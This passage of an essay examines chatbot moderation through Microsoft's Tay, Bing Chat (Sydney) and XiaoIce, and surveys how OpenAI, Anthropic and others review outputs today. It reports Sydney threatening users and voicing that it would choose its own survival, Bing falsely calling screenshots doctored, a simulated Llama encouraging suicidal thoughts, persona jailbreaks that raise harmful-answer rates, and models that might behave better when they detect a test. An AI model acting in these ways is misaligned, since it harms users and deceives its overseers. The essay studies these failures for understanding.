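| By February 14, 2023 | Deleting some of Bing's replies | Output, after display begins | Software | No |
| February 17, 2023 | Limiting turns and clearing old conversations | Access and the text sent to the model | Software, using limits that people set | No |
| By February 21, 2023 | Ending chats about Bing's identity or feelings | Probably system prompt or input | Software | No |
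| About a week later | Making Bing less defensive | Unclear | Unclear | No, but it may have been involved |
| About a week later | Adding tone settings | Unclear, possibly system prompt | The user chooses, software applies the choice | No |
| By spring 2023 | Tagging who said what | Text sent to the model | Software | No |
| By April 2023 | Using classifiers made for the chat features | Input and output | Software | No |
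| By April 2023 | Reviewing users' reports | Output, after the user has seen it | People | No |
| Early 2024 | Strengthening filters after Copilot's threats | Mainly input | Software | No |
| August 2024 | Removing the older mode | Access | People | No |

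## Do the bad outputs prove that nobody was checking?

The messages from Tay and Sydney are strong evidence that no person approved each one before it appeared. They are much weaker evidence that other checks were missing, because filters, live monitoring and later review can all be running while bad messages reach users. A clean record is even harder to interpret, as Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce shows.

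### The argument in steps

The argument from bad messages to missing gatekeepers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a person had approved each message, abusive ones would have appeared only by rare error.
2. Many abusive messages appeared.
3. So no person approved each message.

Suppose a reviewer misses 1 percent of abusive drafts. Out of 1,000 such drafts, about 10 would get through. The chance of 20 or more getting through is about 0.3 percent, so seeing 20 would be a good reason to doubt that this reviewer existed. But if the chatbot had written 2,000 abusive drafts, we should expect about 20 to get through. The argument therefore depends on what share of the abusive drafts got through, which the public can't work out because it sees only the ones that did.

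For Tay, we can estimate that share roughly from the repeat command. If a reviewer had caught 99 of every 100 dictated slurs, the trick would have worked about once in 100 tries, and most users would soon have given up. Instead, it produced many of Tay's worst posts. The first premise is also fairly safe here, since almost anyone would recognize a tweet calling for genocide as abusive. It is less safe for the photo captions, which a reviewer could have judged only by looking at the picture.

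The second premise is weaker for Bing Chat. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft described a handful of bad examples among a million testers. A careful reviewer could have missed just five of 500 hostile conversations, and Bing Chat was probably holding hundreds of thousands of conversations a day. The number of known failures is therefore compatible with human gatekeeping.

The worst conversations, in which the chatbot sent one hostile reply after another, are much harder to reconcile with the idea that a person was checking each reply. If a reviewer had a 1 percent chance of missing each bad reply, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be one in a million. Real mistakes are not independent, because someone who misjudges one reply may misjudge the next. But the same reviewer would still have had to let the chatbot compare a reporter to Hitler and then link him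 to a murder.

The way Bing displayed its answers is even better evidence that nobody approved them first. Users saw each answer while the model was still writing it, so nobody could have reviewed the whole answer beforehand. This would be true even if every answer had been polite.

### Failed reviewers and a tolerant company

Reviewers might have been present but overwhelmed. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, which would have given a single reviewer 0.6 seconds for each. Reading every tweet would have slowed Tay down, and a reviewer who just kept clicking "approve" would have approved each message without checking it. To allow for this possibility, the conclusion should be "no person properly read each message" rather than "no person approved each message." There is no evidence that this happened, however. In his apology, Peter Lee described Tay's filters, user studies and stress tests,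 but he did not mention reviewers.

A filter that ran after the text appeared explains some of what Bing's users saw, such as the disappearing words about hacking that BigDATAwire (2023) described. The filter doesn't change the conclusion about people, but it disproves the broader claim that nothing was checking the output.

Microsoft might also have let odd replies through to learn from them. According to Fortune (2023), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Kevin Roose that he was glad their conversation was "happening out in the open." He also said that the more a user coaxed the model down a "hallucinatory path," the further it moved from reality, and that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations. These comments suggest that Microsoft expected some strange behavior and was willing to study it in public.

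If reviewers were told to let strange replies through, the first premise would fail, because abusive messages would then appear with their approval. But a company that wants to learn from bad replies can read them later, so it has no reason to pay someone to approve each one first. Scott commented after Roose's conversation, so his remarks are not evidence that anyone was watching it. Tolerance better explains why Bing Chat stayed online than how a particular insult reached a user. It doesn't explain Tay well, because Microsoft shut Tay down within a day and apologized.

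### Forged and selected screenshots

Much of the evidence is screenshots, which are easy to fake. MakeUseOf, a technology site, showed this by putting a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side.

Forgery doesn't plausibly explain Tay's bad outputs. The tweets were public, and PCWorld quotes Lee as saying that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for them. A company would be unlikely to apologize for tweets that strangers had made up, though some individual screenshots may still be fake.

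With Sydney, the doubt was more reasonable at first. On February 14, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) attributed the accounts of this behavior to users. Reporters soon saw it for themselves. NPR said that many testers, including its own, had strange experiences with the chatbot (WHYY).

The forum complaint from November 2022 is harder to authenticate. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who helped publicize it, first thought it was a hoax. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points out that the thread shows the same misbehavior that users met in February. The date is a good argument that the complaint was real, because a forger would have had to guess, 11 weeks before the launch, how the chatbot would insult people. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread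 survives.

Bing itself also claimed forgery, calling the screenshots "fake and doctored" when a journalist asked about an article on how users had extracted its secrets. Futurism's *AskBing for a Friend* found the accusation baseless, and Microsoft had already confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine.

Selection is a bigger problem than forgery. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he started his conversation after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the chatbot's limits. His transcript of about 10,000 words is complete, but people read it because it was strange. A routine conversation of that length, such as one in which Bing recommended a rake, would probably not have been published.

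*Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argues that chatbots of this kind give benign answers the vast majority of the time, while most commentary is about the rare failures. This selection can make rare abusive messages look common, though it cannot create them. It therefore weakens the second premise more for Bing Chat, whose conversations were private, than for Tay, whose posts anyone could read at the time.

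### What does not follow

The conclusion is only about whether people approved each message. People also wrote material for Tay, including comedians, and Microsoft employees reviewed some of the prompts that Bing's users sent. Software filters ran on Bing Chat and probably on Tay.

Tay's bad outputs also don't show that other chatbots of the time had no human gatekeepers. NPR (2016) noted in its report on Tay that Facebook's assistant M, a well-known chatbot, relied on "a lot of human help."

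### XiaoIce's quieter record

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, nearly two years before Tay. In his apology for Tay, as quoted by Santa Clara University, Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce and that it was "delighting with its stories and conversations." Tay grew out of XiaoIce, which had not caused a similar scandal.

Reports differ on whether the 40 million were conversations or users. Ars Technica wrote of 40 million conversations, while Fortune (2016) said that XiaoIce chatted with only 15 million of its 40 million users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by XiaoIce's developers, reports more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, so 40 million conversations is far too low. It also reports 20 million users in August 2015 and 150 million a year later, which makes 40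 million users in March 2016 plausible.

It is very unlikely that XiaoIce's quiet record is due to people secretly approving its replies. In a conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a user remarks that XiaoIce always responds within seconds. The developers had collected over 30 billion exchanges by May 2018, an average of about 240 a second. Checking each one for ten seconds would have kept roughly 2,400 people busy.

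Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* cites Lee for a smaller number, a peak of 23 conversations a second. This may be a garbled version of XiaoIce's average of 23 conversation-turns per session, which Zhou and colleagues abbreviate as CPS, an abbreviation that could be misread as "conversations per second". Even if the peak is right, at 23 turns per conversation, each second of new conversations would lead to over 500 replies.

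Automated filtering is a better explanation. For most ordinary conversation, XiaoIce worked roughly like this:

1. Software searched a database of past exchanges and retrieved up to 400 possible replies.
2. Other programs added more candidates, including newly written ones in later versions.
3. A ranking model scored the candidates on how well they fit the conversation and XiaoIce's persona.
4. The software picked at random from those above a set score.
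5. If it found no valid reply, or the user's message contained improper content, it sent a line that people had written in advance.

XiaoIce's developers had removed inappropriate content from its database, along with replies that did not suit its persona. By 2018, 70 percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its past conversations, so deleting one bad sentence could prevent many bad replies. The version running when Tay launched probably relied even more on stored replies, because Microsoft did not add the model that wrote new ones until 2017.

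People also shaped XiaoIce during training by labeling 50,000 dialogues for its ranking model. They gave the highest score to empathetic replies that were likely to keep the conversation going. This rewards warmth, but rude replies can also keep people talking. When one user called XiaoIce shameless, it answered, "Not as shameless as you." Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as an example of the chatbot's humor, and perhaps the user enjoyed it, but a similar line from Bing Chat in February 2023 might have made the news.

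Censorship in China may also have helped. In Ars Technica, Peter Bright suggested that strict controls on speech and users' fear of losing their accounts might have protected XiaoIce. He added that nobody could teach it about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because such messages would be deleted anyway (Santa Clara University). Batke and Edelson explain in *II. Service-Level Censorship* that private companies carry out the censorship on services such as WeChat and Weibo, where XiaoIce was available. If this censorship did protect XiaoIce, part of the moderation happened outside Microsoft's software and would not appear in a description of XiaoIce's design.

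This explanation works better for politics than for ordinary abuse. Users in the paper's examples called the chatbot stupid, a liar and a rogue, so fear did not stop them from insulting it. They may have been much more careful when discussing the government.

Some Chinese chatbots have since combined several checks. Mind Matters (2023) describes a presentation by the Chinese company Qihoo 360 in which software checks both the user's message and the reply for sensitive words, and disconnects the chat if it finds any. Censors also review the outputs manually. Such moderation is therefore feasible, but this system is later and from another company, so it is poor evidence about XiaoIce.

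Finally, XiaoIce's chats were not very private, which made bad replies harder to hide. Users added it to 1.5 million chat groups within 72 hours of its launch, and by August 2015 they had publicly posted more than 6 million sessions. With that much material in public, frequent abuse would have been hard to miss, but rare abuse could easily have stayed hidden because users chose what to post and the platforms could delete it.

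### The removal from QQ

In November 2016, reporters found that XiaoIce evaded questions about Tiananmen Square and about a nickname for President Xi Jinping. When a question contained the words "topple the Communist Party," it replied that the user would take a screenshot if it answered. Microsoft confirmed that it filtered "a range of topics" but would not list them (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*).

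The filters did not catch everything. In the summer of 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce, called XiaoBing in Chinese, from the messaging app QQ, along with BabyQ, a chatbot from the Chinese firm Turing Robot. XiaoBing had reportedly told users that its "China dream is to go to America," a play on one of Xi's slogans. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) traces the quotation to a Financial Times report based on screenshots.

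Reuters' *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017) reports that Tencent confirmed taking both chatbots offline "to undergo adjustments." Tencent did not give a reason. Liu writes in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it was unclear whether the company was censoring itself or following a government order. The removal is therefore certain, and the political remarks probably caused it.

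The BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* attributes the harshest line in the press coverage, about a corrupt political system, to BabyQ, but Reuters could not verify the images. XiaoBing's remark would have been a harmless joke in Seattle, because what counts as a scandal depends on who is reading and who has the power to remove the chatbot. The remark contained no slur or banned name, so a word list would probably have missed it.

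After the removal, Reuters tested a version of XiaoBing still available on WeChat. The bot answered political questions by saying it was "too young to understand." The reply sounds scripted, but a model could also have generated it. In *Programmatic Dreams*, Xu (2018) studied the censorship of two Chinese chatbots by treating the bots as "interlocutors and informants." This approach can show what a chatbot avoids, but to find out why, a researcher would also need to see the software or talk to the people running it.

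### What a quiet record can show

We learn little about why a chatbot has avoided scandal when every possible explanation would have produced the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 95 percent chance of a year without scandal if people approve its messages, 90 percent if it has good filters, and 90 percent if the platform deletes embarrassing posts. A year without scandal should hardly change our minds about which explanation is right. Tay's first day is much more informative, because it would have been almost impossible if competent people had been approving its messages and unsurprising otherwise.

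This matters when a developer moves a chatbot to a new platform or country. Lee wrote that Microsoft's "great experience with XiaoIce" had led to Tay. On Twitter, Tay had a different audience, far more public replies and no Chinese censors deleting what users tried to teach it. If any of those differences had kept XiaoIce out of trouble, Microsoft could not have worked out which from two years of pleasant conversations in China.

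## What do the episodes show about the models themselves?

Sydney's replies are better evidence about the model behind them than Tay's posts, because nobody had dictated Sydney's hostile text. Sydney's replies show that the model tended to turn hostile in certain conversations. Explanations for that tendency are still conjecture, and the replies don't establish that the model had a goal of harming anyone.

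### Echoes and new text

We would expect a system with a goal to pursue it in different circumstances. A person who wanted to spread antisemitism would do so without waiting for instructions. Tay posted an antisemitic remark on command just after declining to comment on the subject, so it seems to have been following its inputs rather than pursuing a goal.

Tay may also have retrieved many of its unprompted posts from stored conversations. If so, we can learn something from an offensive sentence about the stranger who first wrote it and the software that matched it to a question, but hardly anything about any goals Tay had.

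Sydney generated its replies a piece at a time. It was not repeating a reporter's words when it compared him to Hitler, and it turned hostile toward several users who had asked about different things. Something must explain this pattern, but it need not be a goal, just as a novelist can write a convincing threat without wanting to hurt the reader.

### In what sense was Bing Chat misaligned?

In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples of Sydney's behavior in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, since many of the failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. In the comments, he explained that by "misaligned" he meant relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. Sydney was clearly misaligned in that sense, because it threatened users, which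 no company wants its search engine to do.

This is a claim about behavior. It would be true even if the model had no plan to hurt anyone, so it is weaker than the claim that the model had harmful goals.

Hubinger also raised the possibility, which he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat used a larger pre-trained model than ChatGPT and that such failures are harder to remove from more capable models. He cited an earlier paper he had worked on as partial evidence. According to a commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the paper's two largest models expressed a wish for self-preservation about 60 percent of the time before any feedback training, while smaller ones stayed near the 50 percent expected by chance. The difference between the larger and smaller models is modest.

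One commenter objected that the threats might mean nothing, since a model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without computing anything about killing. Others replied that nobody had a principled way to tell empty threats from real planning, and that the difference might matter little once a model could act on what it wrote.

Another commenter proposed a test that compares the chatbot's words with its actions. The user would tell Bing that reading a certain actor's name would put their life in danger, then provoke it by discussing prompt injection. If Bing wanted to harm a user who provoked it, it could write the name. Someone tried this in about five conversations. In most of them, Bing's replies sounded annoyed, sometimes angry, and it ended the chat, but it never wrote the name.

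The result fits a chatbot that produced angry language better than one that was looking for ways to hurt people. But five informal conversations can't settle the question, and Bing may have ended some of them before it had much chance to try.

### Did the model miss part of its training?

Bing Chat's behavior was puzzling partly because ChatGPT behaved much better. A commentary republished by Communications of the ACM called the two systems "basically close siblings" and noted that ChatGPT usually didn't misbehave this way unless users tricked it.

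Gwern, a writer on AI who uses that single name, offered an explanation in the comments on Hubinger's post. He conjectured that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on example dialogues but had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this form of training-time feedback, developers train a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. His argument went roughly like this:

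1. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners but shared as little as possible, so Microsoft probably did not get the data and methods behind ChatGPT's RLHF.
2. ChatGPT's success created a rush, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat only ten weeks after it.
3. RLHF is difficult to set up, while fine-tuning on examples is fairly easy, so engineers in a hurry would choose fine-tuning.
4. A model that has only learned to imitate good dialogues will do well in ordinary conversations and get steadily worse in strange ones.

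The last step describes a known weakness of learning by imitation. If all the example dialogues are polite, the model learns how to continue a polite conversation but has no example of an assistant recovering after it has insulted someone. If it writes an insult, the conversation no longer resembles its examples, and the next reply may be worse. With RLHF, the model produces some bad replies during training, and low scores make such replies less likely.

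Some of the evidence supports Gwern. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, as he had guessed. In a long presentation, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering for the project, mentioned fine-tuning with OpenAI but apparently not RLHF. Gwern also pointed to a later Wall Street Journal report. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and that it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses."

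Gwern later wrote that his theory had been confirmed, but Microsoft confirmed only the part about GPT-4. Others in the discussion pointed out that "fine-tuning" can include RLHF. It isn't clear from the warning about more training which kind was missing. The model was quite likely undertrained, but the claim that it had received no RLHF at all is still conjecture.

Alternatively, Bing Chat may have had plenty of feedback training, but of the wrong kind. One commenter suggested that its developers had trained it to play a different character from ChatGPT and had chosen the personality badly. Human raters who preferred a lively, opinionated assistant could have rewarded some of the traits that later became unpleasant.

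If Gwern is right, Sydney is evidence of what happens when a company skips a step, and much weaker evidence that the step doesn't work. ChatGPT later used GPT-4 too without a comparable scandal, so the model's size was probably not enough to cause the hostility.

### A character from fiction

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The system prompt briefly describes a character, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. Each new message adds to the description or overrides some of it. After an hour, the character may be very different from the one in the system prompt.

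The new character comes from the training data, which contains an enormous number of novels, screenplays and articles. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a love triangle is a familiar plot, so with suitable prompting a chatbot will begin to play the rejected lover. Science fiction often features an AI that attacks people to protect itself, and a chatbot can play that part too.

This fits the published conversations well. Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone," and he had asked about its hidden self before it declared its love. When Marvin von Hagen's conversation turned to a choice between his survival and the chatbot's, Bing wrote that it "would probably choose my own." Von Hagen had published its secret rules, and the exchange resembles a film plot in which a character does something similar shortly before a computer turns on him.

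The role-play account is less helpful in explaining why the part was so easy to bring out in Sydney, since ChatGPT had presumably learned from many of the same stories. The account is also very flexible, because a polite answer about rakes is role-play too. Shanahan and colleagues say that they focus on the model before feedback training, and that it is unclear how such training affects their account. They also cite research in which some forms of RLHF made chatbots more likely to express a wish for self-preservation, so more feedback training would not necessarily have fixed Sydney's behavior.

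A chatbot's threat can be harmful even if it is role-play. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its actions have real consequences whether or not it is playing a part.

### A model that lost track of the conversation

Microsoft blamed Sydney's behavior on confusion in long sessions and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the product, wrote on Twitter that the model was losing track of who had said what, so it started predicting what the user would say next instead of replying.

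Microsoft was in the best position to know this, because it could see in its logs exactly what text the model received. It also had an interest in a technical explanation that made the problem sound rare and fixable. Parakhin said that refreshing the chat would solve the problem. Even if that worked, it wouldn't show that confusion was the cause, because a fresh chat also removes any hostile character the model had been playing. Confusion also doesn't easily explain hostility in a first reply, when there is hardly any conversation to misread.

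These accounts are mostly compatible. The model could have learned the hostile character from fiction, confusion could have kept an argument going, and a lack of feedback training could explain why nothing stopped this behavior. Microsoft or OpenAI could find out how much each factor contributed, because they have the model.

| Account | A test on the February 2023 model | Result that would support the account |
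|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback training | Add RLHF and repeat the same conversations | Hostile replies become much rarer |
| Larger model | Train a smaller and a larger model in the same way | The larger model is more hostile |
| Role-play | Generate the same reply many times, then change the story cues | The character varies and follows the cues |
| Confusion | Mark clearly who wrote each message | Hostility in long conversations mostly disappears |

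Regenerating replies could be especially informative for Roose's conversation. Suppose the model were given 100 new chances to tell him its secret. If it said it loved him in 95 of them, it would have a strong tendency to do so at that point in the conversation. If it sometimes confessed to a crime and sometimes claimed to be a human in an office, it was probably improvising.

### What a limit on turns can hide

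A limit on turns prevents long conversations but doesn't change the model's weights. If a model turned hostile in one of every 100 conversations, always after the user's tenth message, a five-turn limit would keep users from seeing any hostility. If the company then removed the limit, the hostility would return at the old rate.

Good behavior under the five-turn limit was therefore weak evidence that Microsoft had fixed anything in the model. Instructions can hide a tendency in the same way. The Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft Prometheus)* says that the model picked up the name Sydney during training and that Microsoft tried to suppress it through the system prompt. Users soon found that the name was still there.

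There is some evidence that Microsoft changed the models too. When a user asked Parakhin on March 1, 2023, what the new tone settings did, he answered that they involved "multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" and different prompts. His answer is more explicit than anything in Microsoft's April account of its safeguards. It shows that at least some versions of Bing Chat had received RLHF by then, which helps explain the later increases in the turn limit. Gwern inferred from the wording that the earlier model had not received RLHF, but Parakhin did not say so.

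### Running a model without its checks

A tester can separate a model's disposition from the checks around it by removing the checks and repeating the same conversations. For Bing Chat, this would have meant switching off the filter, lifting the turn limit and running the model with and without its system prompt. If the replies stayed civil throughout, the civility came from training, but if they became hostile only without the system prompt, its instructions had been largely responsible for keeping them civil.

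Outsiders can't do this with a company's private model, but they can with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A researcher who runs one on their own computer gets its answers without any company employee reading them or company filter deleting them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used questions from a dataset covering 44 kinds of harm. When the models received only the question, and no moderator checked their answers, they gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of the time.

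The researchers then added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character likely to comply, such as an extremist. The rate of harmful answers rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent.

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. It agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6 percent of 200 samples, so the lowest figures are somewhat uncertain, but errors of that size could not explain the gap between 4.5 and 65.3 percent.

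These models behaved well most of the time with nobody moderating them, even when the question invited a harmful answer. People had shaped the models during training but were not checking their answers. The low rates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that chatbots behave well only because people constantly moderate them.

The comparison with Sydney is imperfect because the questions tested whether a model would help with something harmful, while Sydney's best-known problem was hostility toward people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. The three models also came out in 2024 and 2025, after developers had time to learn from Bing Chat. Their results show that training can produce good behavior without moderators, but not how much of that training the model behind Sydney had.

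### Measuring character inside a model

Researchers have also begun to look for character traits in a model's internal activity. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic's work on "persona vectors" cites Bing's Sydney as an example of a personality shift, along with the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler."

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers find one. They start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect answers that show it and answers that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector as the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

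Researchers can also use the vector to track a trait during a conversation, which might reveal a change before it becomes obvious in the text. But they would need access to the model's activations to measure Sydney this way, so mentioning Sydney as an example doesn't show what was happening inside it.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to measure how far a model is from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had each model play up to 275 other characters, including a ghost, a pirate and a consultant. They then subtracted the average activations for those characters from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

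Researchers tracked how close the models stayed to their assistant role during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other AI models playing the user. For each pairing, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the role when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them.

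Drift from the assistant role made harmful behavior more likely but did not guarantee it. In one experiment with Qwen, the model first played a character and then received a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant role, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character mattered too, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant role.

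These findings complicate Microsoft's emphasis on long sessions. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, explaining 53 to 77 percent of the variation, but it poorly predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. Messages that pressed the model about its own nature were among those that caused drift, and Roose spent much of his conversation asking such questions.

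If Bing's model worked similarly, ending conversations about Bing's feelings may have prevented as many strange replies as limiting the length of conversations. Short conversations can also go wrong. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an open-weight model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift, which they call activation capping. At certain layers of the model, software applies this rule:

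h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activation, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v. The threshold τ is the lowest value allowed for ⟨h, v⟩. For example, if v has length 1 and τ is 5, then when ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the rule adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. When ⟨h, v⟩ is already 5 or more, the rule leaves h unchanged.

In Qwen and Llama, this method reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability. Like a turn limit, it works while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone measuring the disposition that training produced would therefore have to switch off both.

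### Good behavior and aligned goals

If a model behaves well with every outside check removed, that is good evidence that training gave it a disposition to behave well, but it does not prove that the model's goals are aligned.

The disposition may be shallow. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model toward the assistant role but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their jailbreaks support this, since a short character description undid most of the good behavior. A person firmly committed to honesty would not usually abandon it because someone asked them to pretend to be a fraudster. On the role-play account, the polite assistant is also a role, and a model can play it very well without having goals of its own.

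A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If a model were hostile in 1 percent of real conversations but detected nine out of ten tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see hostility in only 0.1 percent of their conversations, a tenth of the real rate. Removing the filters would not help, because the model itself would be changing its behavior. Sydney was not an example, since it insulted people who were openly testing it.

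Realistic tests reduce this risk. Lu and colleagues had a person inspect the simulated conversations to make sure they sounded natural. Microsoft used a model to simulate difficult users, but Parakhin said the model was less creative than real people and "very nice by default." A chatbot being tested this way could learn to recognize the simulated user, or the tests might never include the kind of user who brings out its worst replies.

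For most users, none of this may matter much. Someone asking where a film is showing needs a correct and civil answer, and a trained disposition can provide one whatever the model's ultimate goals. Lu and colleagues found that practical questions, technical problems and editing requests all kept the models in their assistant role. Disposition adequately explains why ordinary conversations usually go well without a moderator.

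Users in distress can push a model out of the assistant role without meaning to. In one simulated conversation, Llama gradually drifted from that role while talking with a user in emotional distress, and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

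## How much do people check chatbots' answers now?

Software screens conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and employees read some of the conversations it flags, mainly to decide what to do about the user. Neither company's published procedures include a person approving replies before users read them.

### What OpenAI's reviewers do

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes safeguards in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively. Classifiers look for replies that go against this training, and software blocks them automatically. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversation to "a small team" that can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. As of August 2025,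 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

People therefore get involved after software has flagged something, and they look at what the user plans to do. The February 2023 argument over a film listing would probably not have reached them this way, because the user wasn't threatening anyone.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the procedure in more detail:

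1. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.
3. They dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a closer look.
4. In a limited number of serious cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

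Bing Chat's filter seems to have judged one message at a time. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation avoids that weakness, but by the time the reviewer sees a worrying pattern, the user has already read the replies.

It is also unclear whether people read everything the software flags. The April 2026 statement implies that they do, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content."

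OpenAI has held some material for a person to check, but that material came from users, not the chatbot. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that when classifiers identified possible child sexual abuse material in an upload, the company temporarily removed the file until a human moderator had reviewed it. Software can now act first on written requests. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, ChatGPT ends a conversation when it identifies a request for such material, and OpenAI may suspend the account. Permanent closure follows a separate review.

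OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training could degrade as they went on. ChatGPT might give a suicidal user a hotline number at first, then offer a harmful answer many messages later. Microsoft had also blamed long sessions for Bing Chat's behavior. Such failures fit the idea that a chatbot's good behavior comes mostly from training.

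OpenAI later tried to improve such conversations by giving the model summaries of safety-relevant context, without adding a person to the conversation. OpenAI reported that in its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Google

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), human trainers review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the better ones. After release, classifiers monitor Claude's conversations with the public in real time. These classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. In its usage policy, Anthropic tells users that these safeguards may block or limit some outputs, and that a block does not mean they have broken a rule.

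Some newer classifiers score a reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop the model partway through. Bing Chat's filter, by contrast, often deleted a reply after the user had read much of it. The user still sees the beginning of a reply that a newer classifier stops, but the classifier acts far faster than a person could.

Filters still make mistakes that no attentive reviewer would make. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the model Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered a downgrade. Anthropic had set strict filters because the underlying model was very good at hacking. The mistake resembles Zo's refusal to discuss a bar mitzvah. Anthropic appears to have corrected it within days.

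Less is public about Microsoft's current reviewers. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* relays reports that contractors could see the prompts, photos and results from the image editor in Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Some of the material was sexual or disturbing, but the contractors' job was to rate how accurate the edits were, not to flag content.

There is even less evidence for Google, and it shows little about who reads conversations with Gemini, its chatbot. Dagens PS's *AI är inte din vän* reports that Google may disclose user data in emergencies, such as bomb threats and school shootings. Google automatically scans for child sexual abuse material, but its policy does not mention reviewing people's searches and reporting them.

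| Developer | What software does | What people do | Can a person stop a reply before the user reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocks replies, flags conversations and ends some of them | Read flagged conversations, ban users and notify police | Not in the published procedure |
| Anthropic | Steers, limits or blocks replies and flags conversations | Read some flagged conversations and report threats | Not in the published procedure |
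| Microsoft | Filters users' messages and Copilot's output | Rate some image edits for accuracy | No sign of it |
| Google | Searches for child sexual abuse material | May disclose data in emergencies | Unclear |

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The best-documented case of human review also shows its limits. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI's systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account.

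According to police, the same user, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

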